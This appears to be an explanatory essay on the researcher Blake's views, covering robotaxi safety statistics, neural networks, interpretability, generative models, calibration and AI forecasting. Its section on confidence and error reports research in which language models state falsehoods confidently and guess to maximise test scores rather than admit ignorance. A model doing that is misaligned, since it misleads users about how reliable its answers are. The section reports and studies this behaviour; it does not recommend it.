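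Also in early 2025, he told a symposium at the University of Macau that companies should be more open about how they measure safety. Macao News reported his example of disengagements, the occasions when a self-driving car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes over. A company can get a low disengagement rate by testing on quiet motorways. Companies also have a lot of discretion over when to disengage, so one that tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt will look less safe than a reckless one.

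Blake also compared error rates. He said Netflix's recommendations are right about 90% of the time, and "no one dies for choosing the wrong movie". Face recognition reaches 99.9%, which is still one mistake in a thousand. For driving, Macao News gives a target of 99.9999999% and describes it as one mistake in a hundred million decisions, though that percentage means one in a billion.

Much also depends on what counts as a decision. A car that makes ten decisions a second at 30 miles an hour makes 1,200 per mile, so one mistake in a hundred million decisions is about one every 83,000 miles. Most of those mistakes would not cause a crash. But if Blake was thinking of miles, the hundred million makes more sense, since Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths for every hundred million miles they drive.

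### How many miles would prove it?

Deaths are so rare, per mile, that it takes an enormous amount of driving to measure the rate. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of p per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is

e^(−pN)

If p is 3/N, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record over N miles is even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the rate. To show that a car causes fewer than one death per hundred million miles, 3/N must be no more than 1/100,000,000, so the car's maker needs at least 300 million miles without a death.

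A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016) made this argument well known. Blake's team cited it in 2018, and Schneier later pointed readers to it in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies keep changing the software.

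Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured sooner. By the end of 2024, weeks before Blake said that AI had no track record, robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver. That was too few miles to conclude much about deaths but enough to start comparing ordinary crashes.

### The record since

Waymo's own published figures covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most. By this count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. A rate based on so few crashes is uncertain, but even its 95% upper confidence bound, about 0.029 per million miles, is roughly a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Waymo's cars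 had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93.

Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It reports driving millions of miles a week, so it has probably passed 300 million miles by now, but the rule for a clean record no longer applies if we count every fatal crash involving its cars. On 19 January 2025, five days before Blake's Cambridge talk, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

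The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the roughly 50 million miles driven up to the end of 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little driving to analyse.

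These human averages include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so neither comparison shows that a Waymo is safer than an alert, sober person. Waymo says the mileage data needed to test that claim don't exist. But the average is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because average drivers would otherwise have driven the trips that robotaxis replace.

The same study supports Blake's complaint about openness. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. The researchers also found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but without mileage they could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Even their figure for Waymo depends on mileage that Waymo supplied. IIHS warns that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

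All of Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, where it has driven much less. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted its freeway driving after cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". One widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass a traffic break, in which police hold back all the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A crash record, like a recogniser, is reliable only for conditions like those it came from, and a closed lane with people working in it is very different from an ordinary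 city street.

Robotaxis have since come fairly close to the roads Blake asked about in Cambridge. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London, in what Wayve (2026) calls the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK. Wayve describes its technology as end-to-end AI, which generally means that one network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions. Such a network need not produce the list of obstacles and probabilities that Blake's 2018 method requires, so his worry about unreadable stages applies especially to it.

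The London cars still have trained operators behind the wheel. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that 15 cars were authorised at the launch. If each covered 150 miles a day, the fleet would take about 365 years to reach 300 million miles. Those miles would also be weaker evidence of safety than Waymo's, because the operators may have prevented some crashes.

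## 2024 to 2026: language models and Blake's change of mind

On 24 April 2024, Blake gave an oral history interview to the University of Edinburgh, almost seven years after he forecast that AI would need to revisit generative models. He spent most of the hour recalling the university in the 1980s. Near the end, the interviewer, Vassilis Galanos, asked what advice he had for young researchers. Blake answered by describing how he had misjudged Geoffrey Hinton, whose decades of work on neural networks led to deep learning.

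Blake said that most people, "including me", had sidelined Hinton for decades. They never expected neural networks to win, and Hinton's persistence looked like a "crazy kind of obsession". Mathematically minded researchers such as Blake also found Hinton hard to follow because he thought by intuition. Blake said that David MacKay and Hinton's former student Chris Williams, who helps to run the oral history project, could translate Hinton's ideas for them.

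Blake traced the long neglect of neural networks to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Its proofs, as he described them, covered networks with an input layer, an output layer and nothing in between. For example, such a network can't learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is on. It calculates ax + by and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t can't be negative. Each input alone has to produce a yes, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds t too, and the network wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. A middle layer solves the problem. One of its units detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the output subtracts the second from the first.

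Blake credited Hinton, "maybe along with others", with seeing that an extra layer made the proofs irrelevant. This account is incomplete, because Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers removed the limits. The field lacked a well-known way to train the middle layer, since a label gives the right output but not what the units in between should produce. Backpropagation, which Hinton and two colleagues made popular in 1986, works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

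Blake changed his mind more gradually than it sounds in the interview. In 2013 he was already asking whether amorphous networks might come to dominate. He could also accept them without giving up probability. Hinton's Boltzmann machine of 1985 is both a neural network and a generative model, and it assigns probabilities in proportion to exp(−E), the same form that Blake showed the mathematicians in Baltimore.

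Even the term "AI" was out of favour for most of this time. Blake recalled that he and his colleagues at Microsoft did not think it "safe" to talk about AI until about 2010. He used to say he did computer vision, which "sounded more sensible", but would now say "AI vision" because more people would come to the talk. He said his memory of this was hazy and thought Edinburgh's AI department had probably used the term more freely.

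Blake's lesson for research funders was to back good researchers and not try to guess which topics will succeed. A funder can't learn from one obsession that proved right how many others failed. But the case does suggest that the consensus of experts, including Blake, was a poor guide for a very long time.

### A worm with 302 neurons

Language models impressed Blake even more than the success of neural networks in general. He said that machines that could answer questions on a broad range of topics and write essays were "just unbelievable". He thought nobody had expected them, and said that even the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov "didn't completely anticipate that".

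Isaac Asimov came fairly close to imagining language models in "The Last Question", a story about a computer that people consult on everything up to the end of the universe. It was published in 1956, the year Blake was born. In 1950 Alan Turing, after whom the institute Blake directed is named, imagined a machine that could defend the wording of its own sonnet. But very few working researchers expected such machines by 2023.

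Blake then said that neuroscience "has completely failed to explain what intelligence is" and that AI "has completely succeeded". A minute or two later he softened the claim, and spoke of AI "going a long way towards explaining" the mystery. The abstract that BCS published for his 2017 Lovelace Lecture had already described machine vision as part of an "adventure in understanding the nature of intelligence".

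Blake expected that tracing the brain's connections would shed no light at all on intelligence, and his evidence was *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Outside the primary school where he helps to teach coding, he had met a father who worked at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where researchers have studied the worm for decades. They know its genes and its complete wiring diagram but, according to Blake, still can't explain how it works. He said it had 306 neurons (the usual count is 302). If knowing all this doesn't explain so small a nervous system, he asked, how could similar knowledge explain a human brain, which has about a hundred billion neurons and wiring that differs from person to person?

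Research on the worm supports part of this. A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strong most of the connections are, or the chemical signals that travel outside them. In a 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the anatomy predicted. Blake was right that the diagram is not enough, but biologists did not know "everything about this worm", and part of what he took for a failure to explain was a lack of measurements.

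The prediction about wiring diagrams did worse. In September 2024, five months after the interview, Lappalainen and colleagues published a model of the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections among 64 types of cell from the fly's wiring diagram, then used deep learning to tune the unknown properties of the cells and connections until the model could detect motion. The model was not trained on recordings from real flies, yet its cells behaved like the fly's own in comparisons with 26 earlier studies. The wiring diagram helped to explain how an animal sees once AI had estimated the values it lacked.

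The worm argument applies equally well to AI, which is a more serious difficulty. Anyone who downloads an open language model has a far better blueprint than any worm biologist has. They know the exact strength of every connection and can record every signal, then rerun the model with any one of them changed. If knowing all this about a worm without being able to explain how it works counts as failure, the same should be true for a language model.

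One very small network shows what a real explanation might look like. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It turned each number into angles and combined them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

When the researchers removed the signals for the few angles the network relied on, its answers became no better than guesses. Removing the signals for the other angles made it slightly more accurate. Their account is an explanation because it describes the network's method and correctly predicts what will break it.

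Nobody can yet do this for a whole large model. Fel, who studies the inner workings of vision models, told the Harvard Gazette that the way they represent what they see is "a beautiful puzzle". Experts disagree about how tangled large networks are. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped establish the view that neurons are hard to read, now thinks most of them are readable. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, disputes this. Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons would be only a start, since the questions in the Kinect recogniser were also readable but did not add up to a useful explanation.

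Blake could reply that there is more than one kind of explanation. Darwin didn't know how an eye grows, but he explained why animals are well adapted by finding a process that is enough to produce adaptation. Language models have done something similar for language. Many researchers believed that a machine could handle language only if people built grammar and meaning into it. An extract from a book by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026) quotes Hinton's answer from a 2018 lecture, that it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". The system gains a great deal of such knowledge during training without anyone putting it there. Prediction from enough text can produce a fluent command of language, which is a discovery about intelligence that neuroscience had not made.

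But it is a discovery about one way of producing the ability, and people probably use another. Meta released its Llama 3 model six days before the interview, after training it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words, about a hundred thousand times fewer. Something in the human brain makes up for that difference, and language models don't reveal what it is. It is therefore defensible to describe what AI has explained as "going a long way", but not as having "completely succeeded".

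### Did generative models come back?

Blake did not mention generative models in the interview, so he left open whether he thought his 2017 forecast had come true. In the broad sense that statisticians use, a generative model is any model of how probable different data are, and by that definition the forecast succeeded spectacularly. A language model gives a probability to any passage of n words by multiplying the probability of each word given the ones before it:

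P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Blake used "generative model" more narrowly, to mean a model of how hidden causes produce an image. A language model has no explicit list of causes, and it is first trained in the same way as what he called an empirical recogniser. The network receives some text and calculates probabilities for the next word. The word that came next serves as the label, and ordinary text supplies trillions of these labels free. By building bigger recognisers, engineers largely avoided the cost of labelling, which had been one of Blake's reasons for going back to generative models.

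Many image generators work by a method called diffusion. During training, a program mixes each picture x with random noise ε:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a runs from 1 (all picture) to 0 (all noise), and the network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes the network's estimate a little at a time. The network gets no explicit information about objects or lighting, but it may learn some anyway. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found in 2023 that they could read a rough map of depth from the signals inside one such generator, trained only on flat pictures. When they altered those signals, the layout of the picture changed to match. But the map is crude and researchers have to extract it, so the generator is still far from a model whose causes an engineer can inspect.

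Blake's kind of model returned most clearly in three-dimensional reconstruction. In 2023, Kerbl and colleagues published a method called Gaussian splatting, which uses photographs of a scene to fill a virtual space with coloured, semi-transparent blobs, often millions of them. The program adjusts the blobs until the images calculated from them match the photographs. This is analysis by synthesis almost exactly as Blake described it in 2014. But the method reconstructs only one scene at a time, and in its basic form it does not identify objects in the scene, such as pedestrians.

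Jamie Shotton, whose recogniser had beaten a generative model in Kinect, later promoted generative models for self-driving. He is now at Wayve. According to the abstract of his May 2025 talk (University of Cambridge, 2025), he would discuss "controllable generative world models" that serve as learned simulators. Wayve had described one of these, GAIA-2, that March. An engineer specifies how the car moves, where the other vehicles and pedestrians are, and what the weather is like, and the model generates video of what the car's cameras would record.

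GAIA-2 comes closer to what Blake forecast than a chatbot does, because it goes from a description of causes to an image. However, it learned to do this from recorded driving, and no equation in it guarantees that a skidding car will move as a real one would. It is also likely to be least reliable on scenes unlike any in its training data, which are the scenes engineers most need a simulator for. Like the program that drew bodies for Kinect, it is used during development.

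So the forecast came true in the now-common sense of the term, while explicit models of causes returned mainly in reconstruction and simulation. Other researchers still expect something closer to what Blake had in mind. *Beyond the symbols vs signals debate* (2024), the Royal Society's announcement of a meeting that October, argued that emulating human intelligence will take both machine learning and compositional reasoning, which builds complex ideas from simpler parts.

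### Confidence and error in language models

Blake argued that machines should use probability so that they can act on how likely an interpretation is, as well as on which one is most likely. Language models calculate probabilities at every word, and their first stage of training favours probabilities that match how often each word actually comes next. The penalty for each word is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is so large when the second word appears.

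Later training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the two on multiple-choice exam questions. They differed by less than one percentage point on average after the first stage of training, and by about seven points after the training that turned the model into a helpful assistant.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explained why models state falsehoods confidently. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of birthdays will probably be missing from it. The statistical argument for this goes back to Turing's wartime codebreaking. A model that always answers will get nearly all of the missing birthdays wrong. It could say that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer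 and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores more on average than admitting ignorance.

The paper proposes announcing a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 75%, the deduction is 3 points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is then p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points, which is positive only if p is above 75%. By the same reasoning, a car should slow for a shape that is probably not a pedestrian.

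OpenAI gave an example of how the scoring method affects a comparison of models. On a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, though it made nearly three times as many errors. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but users of newer models have the same reason to ask for the error rate.

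Training can also directly reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained a model to output a confidence q with each answer. They gave it one point for a correct answer, then subtracted (1 − q)² if the answer was right or q² if it was wrong. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance that the answer is right. On the kind of question used in training, this method cut calibration error by about 90% and barely changed accuracy.

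Good calibration isn't enough by itself, though. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. A good result on one set of questions also may not carry over to very different ones, for the same reason that a recogniser's test score may not.

### How far expectations missed

Blake seems to have said nothing in public about language models or the wider dangers of AI in 2025 or 2026. The University of Cambridge's abstract of his January 2025 talk and the Macao News report on his Macau talk deal with self-driving cars, and his website lists nothing on either subject. Blake didn't discuss the dangers in the 2024 interview either, although Hinton had lectured on them in Oxford two months earlier, according to Cherwell. He mentioned the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park,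 but only because it had revived the reputation of his former boss, Donald Michie.

Experts' forecasts remained too cautious even after the surprise that Blake described. In December 2024, eight months after the interview, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

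Twenty-one months later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. By October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. Few people had predicted this kind of progress. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had done so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

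Other forecasts of AI's abilities were also too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks one of his mistakes was to extrapolate the scores in a straight line. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so models can score very low on a benchmark shortly before they master it.

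Todd's scoring is biased toward finding that forecasts were too slow. He published it in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow but, in most cases, could not yet have proved too fast. Some forecasts were too fast: Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were arriving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

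Self-driving cars had surprised Blake in the opposite direction, taking much longer than their makers promised. One likely reason for the difference is that mistakes are more dangerous on the road. A team of AI agents can try thousands of wrong proofs without hurting anyone, and a proof checker, which applies explicit rules written by people, can reject every one of them. This arrangement resembles the partnership Blake recommended in 2014, in which a trained network makes the first guess and an explicit model tests it against the evidence. A driving system can train in a simulator, but on the road it has to act within a fraction of a second, and no checker can certify beforehand that its guess about the shape ahead is right.
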